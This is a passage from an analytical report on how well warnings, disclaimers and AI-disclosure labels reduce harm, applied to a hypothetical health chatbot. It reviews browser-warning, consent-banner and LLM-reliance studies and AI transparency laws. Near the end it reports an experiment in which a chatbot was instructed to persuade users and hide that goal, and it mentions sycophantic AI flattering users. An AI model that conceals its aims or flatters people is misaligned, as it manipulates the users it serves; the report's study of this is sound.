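Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings. Of those who clicked through a warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. If a team puts the useful part of its notice behind a "Learn more" link, very few people are likely to read it.

Akhawe and Felt review earlier laboratory studies of warnings that interrupt people and passive warnings, which don't. Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. The attack succeeded against 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. In an eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen, none of the 16 participants looked at the browser's security indicators while browsing normally. These studies were small, and people may take more risks in a laboratory because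 they feel safe there. But a line of small text under a chat window is also a passive warning, and it also competes for attention with whatever the user came to do.

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues separated the effect of a warning's wording from the effect of its design. They rewrote Chrome's SSL warning in simpler language and also redesigned it, making the safe choice a bright blue button and hiding the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They assigned pre-release users of Chrome to different versions of the warning and recorded how often people chose not to continue.

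| Version | Users who stayed safe |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design on grey | 58.3% |
| New text, new design on yellow | 53.3% |

The new text added about one percentage point, and the new grey design added another 26. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the share of users who stayed safe rose from 37% to 62%, so the effect was not limited to enthusiasts who try early versions.

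The researchers hoped the new warning would help people understand the danger, but it largely failed to do so. In a separate survey, they showed people the text of a warning and asked which of two things might happen if they ignored it while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, up from 37.7% with the old Chrome text but no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The new warning made people safer mainly by making the safe choice easier and more prominent.

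A browser can offer a safe choice that works even for people who don't understand the warning, because leaving the page ends the danger. But a user who leaves the health chatbot still needs to know the right dose for a sick child. Unless the screen offers another way to find out, such as a button that calls a pharmacist, there may be no safe choice to make prominent.

Even the Chrome redesign had a smaller effect than the chatbot's register entry implies. It reduced the share of people who continued from 69.1% with the old warning to 41.7%, a relative drop of about 40%. The same relative drop would reduce 200 harmful acts to about 121.

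### Consent banners and terms of use

Many organisations put their warnings in the terms of use or ask people to click "I agree". Most people click without reading, so clicks, though easy to count, are weak evidence that users have accepted a risk or will take care.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did read only a small part. If the chatbot's users did the same, 10 to 20 in every 10,000 would open the terms. Even if the terms told users to check every dose and everyone who opened them obeyed, the clause would prevent less than one harmful act, assuming these people were as likely as other users to be among the 200.

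Consent banners appear on the page itself, so people see them, but what they click depends heavily on the layout. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie notice on a German website for more than 80,000 visitors. People interacted most with a notice in the lower left of the screen. They were more willing to accept tracking when offered a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The researchers estimated that if sites asked about each purpose and left every option off by default, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to third-party cookies.

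Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) ran a smaller experiment with 40 people in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*. Removing the opt-out button from the first page of the banner increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page reduced it by 8 to 20 points. Blocking the page with the notice, rather than placing it at the edge, made no difference to consent. This complicates the lesson from browser warnings, because an interruption gets people to choose something, but many will choose "accept" if that is the easiest way to dismiss it.

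A recorded click on "I agree" doesn't show whether someone read the text and agreed, misunderstood it, or wanted to see the page. Moving one button changed the result by more than 20 points, which wouldn't happen if clicks mainly reflected people's considered views about their data. Browser warnings provide a more direct example. In a laboratory study by Dhamija and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt also review, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through an SSL warning without reading it. Only one participant could later tell the researchers what it had said.

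The same applies to the condition in the UK government's Assist tool, "I will check my outputs before using them". A log of acceptances is good evidence that people clicked the box, but it doesn't show how many of them checked an output the following week. The team would have to count those checks before crediting the condition with reducing risk.

### Habituation

A notice that works the first time may stop working because of habituation, the decline in attention to a message that people see repeatedly. Wogalter and colleagues describe a general finding that people are less likely to notice a warning the more often they have encountered it.

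In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) measured brain activity while people repeatedly viewed security warnings. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. The decline was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

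A weaker brain response to a repeated warning does not necessarily mean that people are less safe. Someone who has learned what a warning says may not need to look at it closely again, and Wogalter and colleagues note that a familiar warning can still remind people of the danger. To find out whether habituation makes people less safe, researchers have to check what people do as well as where they look.

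In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) first combined fMRI with eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell during the week but partly recovered between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings substantially less often as the weeks went on, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance varied.

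Outside the laboratory, however, warnings don't always lose their effect over time. Several months after the release of Chrome's redesigned SSL warning, 61% of people still heeded it, compared with 62% at the start. Felt and colleagues report that most users see at most one such warning a month, so they have little chance to get used to it. In the earlier browser study, though, Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer, the most frequent kind of SSL warning, but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. They also decided faster on the frequent kind. This is consistent with people tiring of a warning they see often, but the errors differ in other ways too.

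The effects of cigarette warnings seem to fade more slowly. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, includes a 2009 study by Borland and colleagues of smokers in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. Both graphic and text-only warnings lost some of their effect over time, but Canada's warnings held up better than the UK's.

How much habituation matters for the health chatbot depends on who uses it. A parent who asks one question every few months may read the notice almost as if it were new each time. A clinic worker who reads 30 answers a day sees it about 600 times in a month of 20 working days. The team could therefore run a fair test on new users, find a real effect, and still overestimate the notice's effect on regular users.

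Changing the notice periodically may help. Wogalter and Brelsford found that people learned more about the hazards of alcohol from labels with rotating warnings than from a single label, and the e-cigarette researchers also recommend rotating several messages. But rotation only helps with attention, not with the later steps.

### What a permanent footer lacks

Wogalter and colleagues recommend four parts for a warning: a signal word such as "Warning", the hazard, its consequences and an instruction for avoiding it. They allow designers to leave out a part that is obvious from the others. "AI can make mistakes" names a hazard only vaguely and has no signal word, consequences or instruction. A fuller version for the chatbot might be "Warning: this dose may be wrong. Too much paracetamol can damage a child's liver. Check the dose on the packet or with a pharmacist."

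They also advise placing a warning close to the hazard in both space and time. In one experiment they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet that they were working with. A chatbot footer does reasonably well here, since it is on the same screen as the answer. Compared with a browser's malware warning, it has few of the other features that seem to matter:

| Feature | Browser malware warning | Permanent chatbot footer |
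|---|---|---|
| Is close to the hazard | Yes | Yes |
| Appears only when there is a specific reason for concern | Yes | No |
| Interrupts people before they act | Yes | No |
| Makes the safe choice the easiest one | Yes | No |
| Makes clear what to do | Yes, leave the site | Only if the team adds an instruction |
| Is rare or changes its appearance | Usually rare | No |

No experiment has tested all of these features against one another, and they tend to occur together, so it is hard to know how much each contributes. A warning that interrupts people, for example, usually also offers them a choice. The best evidence for any one comparison is the Chrome experiment, in which changing the design had a far larger effect than changing the words.

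Rewording the footer is therefore a weak remedy by itself, although it is easy and a clear instruction gives users something to do. The team could also show the paracetamol warning only when an answer contains a dose, and include a button for calling a pharmacist. Users would have to respond to the warning before the dose appeared. Fewer users would see it, and only when they needed it. But if nearly all the doses were correct, regular users would soon learn to dismiss this warning too.

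## Warnings that an AI answer may be wrong

Researchers have also tested notices on AI answers, which are more relevant to the health chatbot's team. In one experiment, a reminder to verify the answer reduced over-reliance by about a fifth on one of two tasks. In another, the standard ChatGPT warning made no measurable difference. Other studies measured only how much people trusted the AI, which isn't enough to tell whether a lower risk score is justified.

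### Why lower trust is not enough

Suppose that users follow half of the health chatbot's 400 wrong answers, as before, and 80% of its 9,600 correct ones. A new notice then makes them a quarter less likely to follow an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Harmful acts fall from 200 to 150, but users also follow fewer correct answers, 5,760 instead of 7,680. For each harmful act that the notice prevents, about 38 more people ignore good advice. The notice may still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does serious harm and ignoring good advice does little. A survey showing that trust had fallen would not be enough to work out any of these numbers.

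Trust can also fall without any change in behaviour. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots and similar advisers, separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance. A user can be sceptical but too busy to check, or can check and miss the error. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when people rely less on an AI after a warning, the reason is often unclear.

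A risk register needs to measure reliance, but counting how often people agree with the AI doesn't measure it well. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and point out that people may agree with an AI because they had already reached the same answer. They also conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

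### Measuring appropriate reliance

One solution is to ask each question twice. People answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. The researchers count only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice, because only those people had to choose between the two. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used this method to test notices on advice from a large language model (LLM), with three measures:

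- *Relative LLM reliance* (RLR) is the share of helpful advice that people follow. Advice is helpful if following it would improve the person's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of unhelpful advice that people reject. The rate of over-reliance is therefore 1 − RSR.
- The *appropriate reliance ratio* is RLR / (1 − RSR), the rate at which people follow helpful advice divided by the rate at which they follow unhelpful advice.

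A ratio of 1 means that people follow both kinds of advice equally often, which is no better than choosing at random. A higher ratio means they can tell the two apart to some extent.

Suppose that 100 people receive helpful advice and 80 follow it, while another 100 receive unhelpful advice and 50 follow it. RLR is 0.8, RSR and over-reliance are both 0.5, and the ratio of RLR to over-reliance is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If the notice makes everyone a quarter less likely to follow any advice, RLR falls to 0.6 and over-reliance to 0.375. The ratio is still 1.6 because people have become more cautious without getting better at recognising bad advice.

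The ratio can be misleading on its own. If people followed 4% of the helpful advice and 1% of the unhelpful advice, the ratio would be a high 4, but people would be ignoring almost all the helpful advice. The health chatbot's team should look at over-reliance first, because it leads to harmful acts, and use the other two measures to see what is lost by reducing it.

### A line reminding people to verify

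Bo and colleagues recruited 400 US crowdworkers and analysed the answers of the 397 who passed their attention checks. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After answering each question, they saw advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers chose at random between good and bad advice they had prepared, so half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

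The researchers randomly assigned about 100 people to each of four designs. The control group saw plain advice with a short explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a line that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw red shading on the words the model had chosen with the least certainty. A fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

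These are the results for the logic questions. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference from the control group at least this large if the design had no effect.

| Design | Helpful advice followed (RLR) | Unhelpful advice rejected (RSR) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 0.71 (*p* = .2) | 0.56 (*p* = .05) | 1.62 (*p* = .04) |
| Shaded words | 0.52 (*p* = .1) | 0.62 (*p* = .01) | 1.35 (*p* = .2) |
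| No final answer | 0.58 (*p* = .2) | 0.63 (*p* = .002) | 1.54 (*p* = .09) |

Over-reliance fell from 0.56 in the control group (1 − 0.44) to 0.44 with the reminder (1 − 0.56), a relative drop of about 21%. A drop of that size would leave nearly 160 of the health chatbot's 200 harmful acts. People who saw the reminder also followed slightly more of the helpful advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

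The other two designs reduced over-reliance more, by about a third, but people also seemed to follow less of the helpful advice. Only the simplest design significantly improved appropriate reliance. It also took people little time, whereas they spent much longer on advice without a final answer.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to defend a one-line notice, but the result is fragile. The most obvious problem is that the improvement did not carry over to the jars. There, Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

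weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight runs from 0, if someone ignored the advice, to 1, if they adopted it completely. The researchers tried three cut-offs for what counts as reliance, from any movement towards the advice to almost complete adoption, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio at any of them. At the strictest cut-off, the reminder seemed to make people more cautious in general. They rejected more of the unhelpful advice (0.79, up from 0.68, *p* = .02), but they may also have adopted less of the helpful advice (0.39, down from 0.47, *p* = .2).

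The difference between the tasks may matter for health advice. People can find the flaw in a logical argument by rereading it, but they can't count the jellybeans at the bottom of a jar from a photograph. If that explains the results, a reminder works best where users can judge the answer. Bo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the advice about the jars was longer and took more effort to follow. They also warn that results on one task may not hold on another.

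The reminder also did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate. Across all four designs, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% after the advice, and no design differed significantly from the control group. This may be partly because the researchers counted keeping a wrong first answer as successful self-reliance when the advice was also wrong. Most first answers were wrong, so many people who resisted bad advice kept a wrong answer of their own. Similarly, a parent who rejects a chatbot's wrong dose but guesses another wrong dose has not avoided the harm.

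The statistical evidence is also weak. The rise in self-reliance did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of *p* < .05. The two tasks, three measures, three new designs and several cut-offs produced 36 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for making so many. They had committed to this plan in advance, which is better than choosing tests after seeing the data, but about two of the 36 would pass by chance if none of the designs had any effect. Eight passed, so the designs probably did something, but one *p*-value of .04 among those eight is weak evidence for the reminder.

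The tests also appear to be one-sided. When a design scored the same as the control group, the reported *p*-value was .5, whereas a two-sided test would give about 1. Two-sided tests would roughly double the reminder's *p*-values, to .08 and .10.

After seeing advice, each group answered the logic questions a second time, giving about 200 answers, roughly half of them after wrong advice. The 12-point drop in over-reliance is therefore a difference of about a dozen decisions. A rough 95% interval for the relative drop runs from a slight increase in over-reliance to a reduction of nearly half, so the 21% relative drop is only a starting estimate of the effect of reminders.

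Finally, the participants weren't much like the users of a health chatbot. They saw the reminder up to four times in one sitting, too few times to get used to it. They had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which encourages people to think, whereas a worried parent may have no answer in mind. The researchers had also asked participants not to look anything up, so they could only "verify" the advice by thinking again. A parent who can read the leaflet in the medicine box might benefit more from the reminder. But half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, compared with 4% of the chatbot's answers, so the parent would have far less reason to keep heeding the reminder.

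### The standard warning and a classroom disclaimer

A more recent experiment tested a sentence almost identical to the one the health chatbot's team added. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for whichever diagnosis they had not chosen. Half of them also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

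Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The title's claim that such warnings "fail" is stronger than this result supports. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so if 15.3% of diagnoses change without a warning, the rate with one could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. As Kıyak and colleagues acknowledge, few students took the advice, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The researchers also made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so the advice was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and the experiment can't show whether the warning helped students reject bad advice.

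The students were training to make diagnoses and may have doubted ChatGPT before anyone warned them. A warning might do more to make parents cautious when they ask about a fever, but parents have less medical knowledge for judging the answer.

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a disclaimer under more natural conditions, on an assignment in a university databases course. The 199 students who completed it first answered one multiple-answer question alone, then revised their answer with access to a tutor built on GPT-4. For about half of them, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to be careful about its accuracy.

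The tutor did poorly on this question, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after using it. Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 and the others lost 0.14 (*p* = .06). Those who saw it also made slightly fewer changes to their answers, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26 (*p* = .19). Both differences favour the disclaimer, but neither is statistically significant, and they come from one question in one course. Bo, Kumar and colleagues still recommend disclaimers as an easy way to reduce over-reliance. That is reasonable advice about whether to add a disclaimer, but much weaker support for lowering a risk score.

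Students with the disclaimer also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (*p* = .03). The researchers think the disclaimer may have prompted them to explain their questions more carefully. But some students did not see checking as their job. One wanted a guarantee that exam mistakes caused by the tutor's information would count against the tutor. A user with that attitude could understand a disclaimer and still not check the answers.

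Some research on health advice is more positive. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, an evaluation of several language models, calls the evidence on disclaimers inconclusive and dependent on context. It cites one study in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional, which is what the chatbot's team wants users to do.

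In theory, disclaimers could also make people trust an AI more, because admitting to mistakes seems honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found this view in some written comments from a survey of 52 people, but the survey is weak evidence. It was small, and respondents rated their own trust and the disclaimer's influence on them rather than making decisions. They rated that influence almost as high for texts with no disclaimer (3.12 out of 5) as for texts with a bold one (3.40), so these ratings can't show what disclaimers do.

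### Explaining the risks in more detail

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller explanation of the risks against a one-sentence warning, with 500 US adults. A baseline group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated health chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each of which named a risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. They had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate how important it was. Everyone read the same five health conversations and then answered questions about trust.

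The cards lowered trust in AI to an average of 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 in the baseline group, which had seen only the sentence. This is a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (*d* = −0.45), meaning that about two-thirds of the baseline group trusted AI more than the average card reader did. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks (*d* = −0.26). Adding explanations of how language models work made no clear difference.

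Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, but confidence was slightly lower, at 3.85 compared with 3.97, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = .227). The written comments may explain why. Many people concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few wrote what they would verify or how. The sentence "AI can make mistakes" doesn't tell people that either, but these people had read a series of cards about the hazards.

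The cards' effects varied between people. In the baseline group, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people, which was probably an improvement. Confidence rose only among people who already knew more about AI, and it fell most among those who like analytical thinking least. Losing confidence isn't necessarily bad if the confidence was unjustified. In Bo, Wan and Anderson's logic task, people became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after the right one.

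The effects also varied with what people wanted from AI. After reading the cards, people were less likely to prefer AI to an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They still preferred AI for emotional companionship, possibly because a warning about errors seems irrelevant to someone who wants company.

The experiment doesn't show whether "AI can make mistakes" works, because every group saw a notice. It also doesn't show that the cards reduce harm, because the researchers measured trust, preferences and confidence, and nobody had to decide whether to act on an answer. The trust questions did ask whether people would feel comfortable acting on AI advice, but their answers may not match what they would do if an AI gave them the wrong dose of a medicine. A warning can change attitudes without changing behaviour, as happened in *Warning labels shift perceptions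 of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment on AI that flatters its users.

### Doubt about a particular answer

The chatbot's notice appears under every answer, so reading it doesn't change the 4% chance that any given answer is wrong. The notice may correct a belief that the chatbot never makes mistakes, or prompt people to use knowledge they already have. But users must rely on their own ability to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

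A message that appears only when an answer is doubtful can supply some of that ability. Suppose the chatbot could flag 80% of its wrong answers, at the cost of also flagging 5% of its correct ones:

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 480 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,120 | under 1% |

Users would have 800 answers to check instead of 10,000, and two in five checks would find an error. If they checked every flagged answer successfully and still followed half of the wrong answers that were not flagged, 40 of the 200 harmful acts would remain. A flag placed on answers at random would achieve none of this by itself, because 4% of the answers in each row would be wrong.

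Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, tested what happens when doubt appears in the answer itself. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). These are the shares of questions that people answered correctly:

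| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with general doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |

When the AI was wrong, first-person doubt raised people's accuracy from 33.0% to 47.8%. So people ended up with the AI's wrong answer 52.2% of the time instead of 67.0%, a relative drop of about 22%. This is close to the 21% for the reminder to verify, although the measures differ, because these people gave no first answer and some would have been wrong anyway. People without the AI got 35.3% of the same questions wrong. By that comparison, the AI added about 32 percentage points of error, and first-person doubt removed about 15 of them.

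Kim and colleagues had not planned in advance to analyze right and wrong answers separately, so that analysis deserves less confidence than their main result, a rise in overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8% with first-person doubt. The effect of general doubt was smaller and not significant, so a small change in wording may matter. The researchers also excluded 38% of the responses they collected because of quality problems, and the remaining participants may have been more careful than ordinary users.

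The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so the phrase appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones and gave no information about which were which. It seems to have helped by leading people to look elsewhere. With first-person doubt, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the doubtful answers, compared with 23.0% of the others. However, when the AI was right, doubt reduced accuracy by three or four percentage points. A notice that doesn't indicate which answers are wrong can therefore reduce over-reliance when people have the time and means to check, as these paid participants did.

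The experiment also suggests that asking people whether they check an AI's answers is an unreliable way to find out. Participants said they used the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the titles of the links. A service that relies on users opening its links, as GOV.UK Chat does, should count clicks.

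Expressions of doubt should work better if they reflect the model's actual uncertainty. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) describes two gaps between models and their users. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how confident a model is in its answers and how confident people are in them. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model and its users can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Putting the same disclaimer on every answer might reduce the calibration gap by lowering everyone's confidence, but it can't do much about the discrimination gap.

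UC Irvine researchers (2025) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct, using 40 questions per person. People consistently overestimated the accuracy of the model's ordinary answers. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, using "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", people's judgements became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate, so long explanations from a chatbot could undo some of the benefit.

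These participants judged answers but did not act on them, so the result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any particular reduction in harm. Raees and Papangelis list displays of an AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed.

The approach also depends on the model doubting the answers that are wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested two models on ten fictional eye emergencies. Many answers included a disclaimer, for example that the AI was not a physician. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear correlation with the share that were potentially harmful. These disclaimers would therefore have given users almost no help in spotting dangerous answers, even though a disclaimer inside an answer looks like a comment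 on that answer.

A flag that misses many errors could increase harm if users took its absence as approval. Suppose the health chatbot flagged only 20% of its wrong answers, leaving 320 unflagged, and users became willing to follow 70% of those. That would cause 224 harmful acts, more than the original 200, even if nobody followed a flagged answer. The team would need to measure how many errors the flag misses and how users treat unflagged answers.

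A middle course is to show a warning only on topics where the system often fails. Blanchard and colleagues consider such targeted information more promising than general warnings, which had the weakest and most mixed effects in their review. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it appropriately, across three kinds of task. By contrast, people in an experiment by Spearing and colleagues became more sceptical of AI in general but were no less influenced by specific false claims. The evidence for targeting is still limited, but a warning that appears only with doses, for example, doesn't require a model that can detect its own errors. The health chatbot's team would only need to check in its own tests whether most of the errors involve doses.

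## Notices that a system is AI and notices about how it behaves

A notice can identify a system as AI ("You are chatting with an AI") or describe how it behaves ("This chatbot recommends our sponsor's medicines first"). The second kind gives users a reason to doubt particular answers. In experiments, labels that only identified a system as AI made no measurable difference to its influence. Telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them roughly halved its effect on their opinions, but warning them that a chatbot might flatter them had much less effect.

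### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Providers can omit it if the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Article 50 does not require providers to repeat the notice, or to tell chatbot users how often the system is wrong or what instructions it follows.

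The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, says the notice is meant to help people make informed decisions and "calibrate their trust in the content". It also says the "obvious" exception should be read narrowly, and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give more detail, but apply only after formal adoption. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) adds the aim of reducing the risk of deception and manipulation, though a label can correct a false belief about who is talking without making manipulation any less effective.

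California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It probably does not cover a chatbot that only gives health information. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If they know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, they must also remind the minor to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human.

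SB 243 also requires a notice that refers users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. This notice is more like a browser's malware warning than an AI label, because it appears for a specific reason and directs people somewhere safer.

A newer law, signed on 10 September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's special duties for known minors, including the three-hourly reminder. The replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. Most new California laws take effect on 1 January, and the section that deletes the old duties gives no other date, so there may be a six-month gap with no required reminder.

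From July 2027, operators that let children use their chatbots must repeat the AI notice periodically in long conversations, in language suited to a child. By default, they must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day, so a child would never reach a three-hour reminder unless a parent had changed the limit. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively or claiming to be human. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the law. The time limits and the measures against flattery and claims to be human change what the chatbot does, so they can protect a child who ignores every notice.

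### A chatbot that tries to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of notice in the week before Article 50 took effect. They asked 1,500 UK adults to chat with an AI about one of 60 policies for two to six rounds. They described the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They had instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

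The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group saw no notice. The second group read on a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge that they were about to talk to a chatbot and not a person. They had to spend at least ten seconds on the card, and banners repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with an added box that began "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Their card also stated the chatbot's assigned position and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

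| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label did not make the chatbot less persuasive. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the researchers estimated that the label changed the shift in opinion by only 0.06 points. Disclosing the intent and instructions as well reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). That interval runs from about a third to three-quarters of the control group's shift.

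A conventional significance test can't show that a notice has no effect. The experiment on medical students found almost no difference but was too small to exclude a fairly large effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr avoided this problem with an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction, or about 0.15 standard deviations in their pilot data, would be too small to matter.

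They then ran two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the label increased the shift by 3.7 points or more, and one against the possibility that it reduced it by at least as much. The estimate has a standard error of 1.23 points, so the distances from the two limits, in standard errors, are:

(3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 ≈ 2.96 and (0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 ≈ 3.06.

Both test statistics exceed about 1.65, the threshold for rejection at the 5% level, so the researchers could rule out effects of 3.7 points or more in either direction. Equivalently, the whole 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, lies between −3.7 and 3.7. The interval covers 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

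The limit of 3.7 points was quite generous, since a label that reduced the shift by that much would have removed 29% of the chatbot's effect. But the interval is narrower than the limit, and its lower end corresponds to a reduction of about 16%. If a label reduced the health chatbot's 200 harmful acts by 16%, about 168 would remain, which is still in likelihood band 4.

The result is probably due to almost everyone already knowing they were talking to an AI. When the researchers asked afterwards, 98% of the control group said so, and 29.5% said they remembered a label they had never seen. The label could therefore have told at most about 2% of people something new. Even if the chatbot had then failed to persuade any of them, the average shift would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point (0.02 × 12.6). Poor visibility can't explain the result, because 97.8% of the people who were shown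 the label remembered it.

The experiment therefore tested the label in a setting where it was already almost obvious that the system was AI, which is where Article 50 adds least. An AI voice on the telephone might fool more people, who would then learn something from the label, but the label still might not make the caller less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with an AI were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

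### What the intent disclosure adds

The intent disclosure seems to have made people more likely to argue back. Those who saw it were more aware that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, and 15.5% openly disagreed with it in the chat, compared with 7.1% of the control group. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 policies. People who saw the disclosure did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group.

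The experiment did not test the parts of the disclosure separately, so it is not clear which one made the difference. People already knew a campaign had contacted them, so they could have guessed that it wanted their support. The card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their minds and to conceal this. The concealment may have bothered people more than the persuasion.

The researchers measured how far opinions moved, but not whether they moved towards better-supported views. Someone who dismisses a true statistic because it came from a campaign's chatbot has become more cautious, but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign, and the researchers point out that it could also make people think worse of governments that use chatbots to inform the public.

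The effect may also fade as people get used to the disclosure. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been fairly persuasive, so the result does not represent an average conversation.

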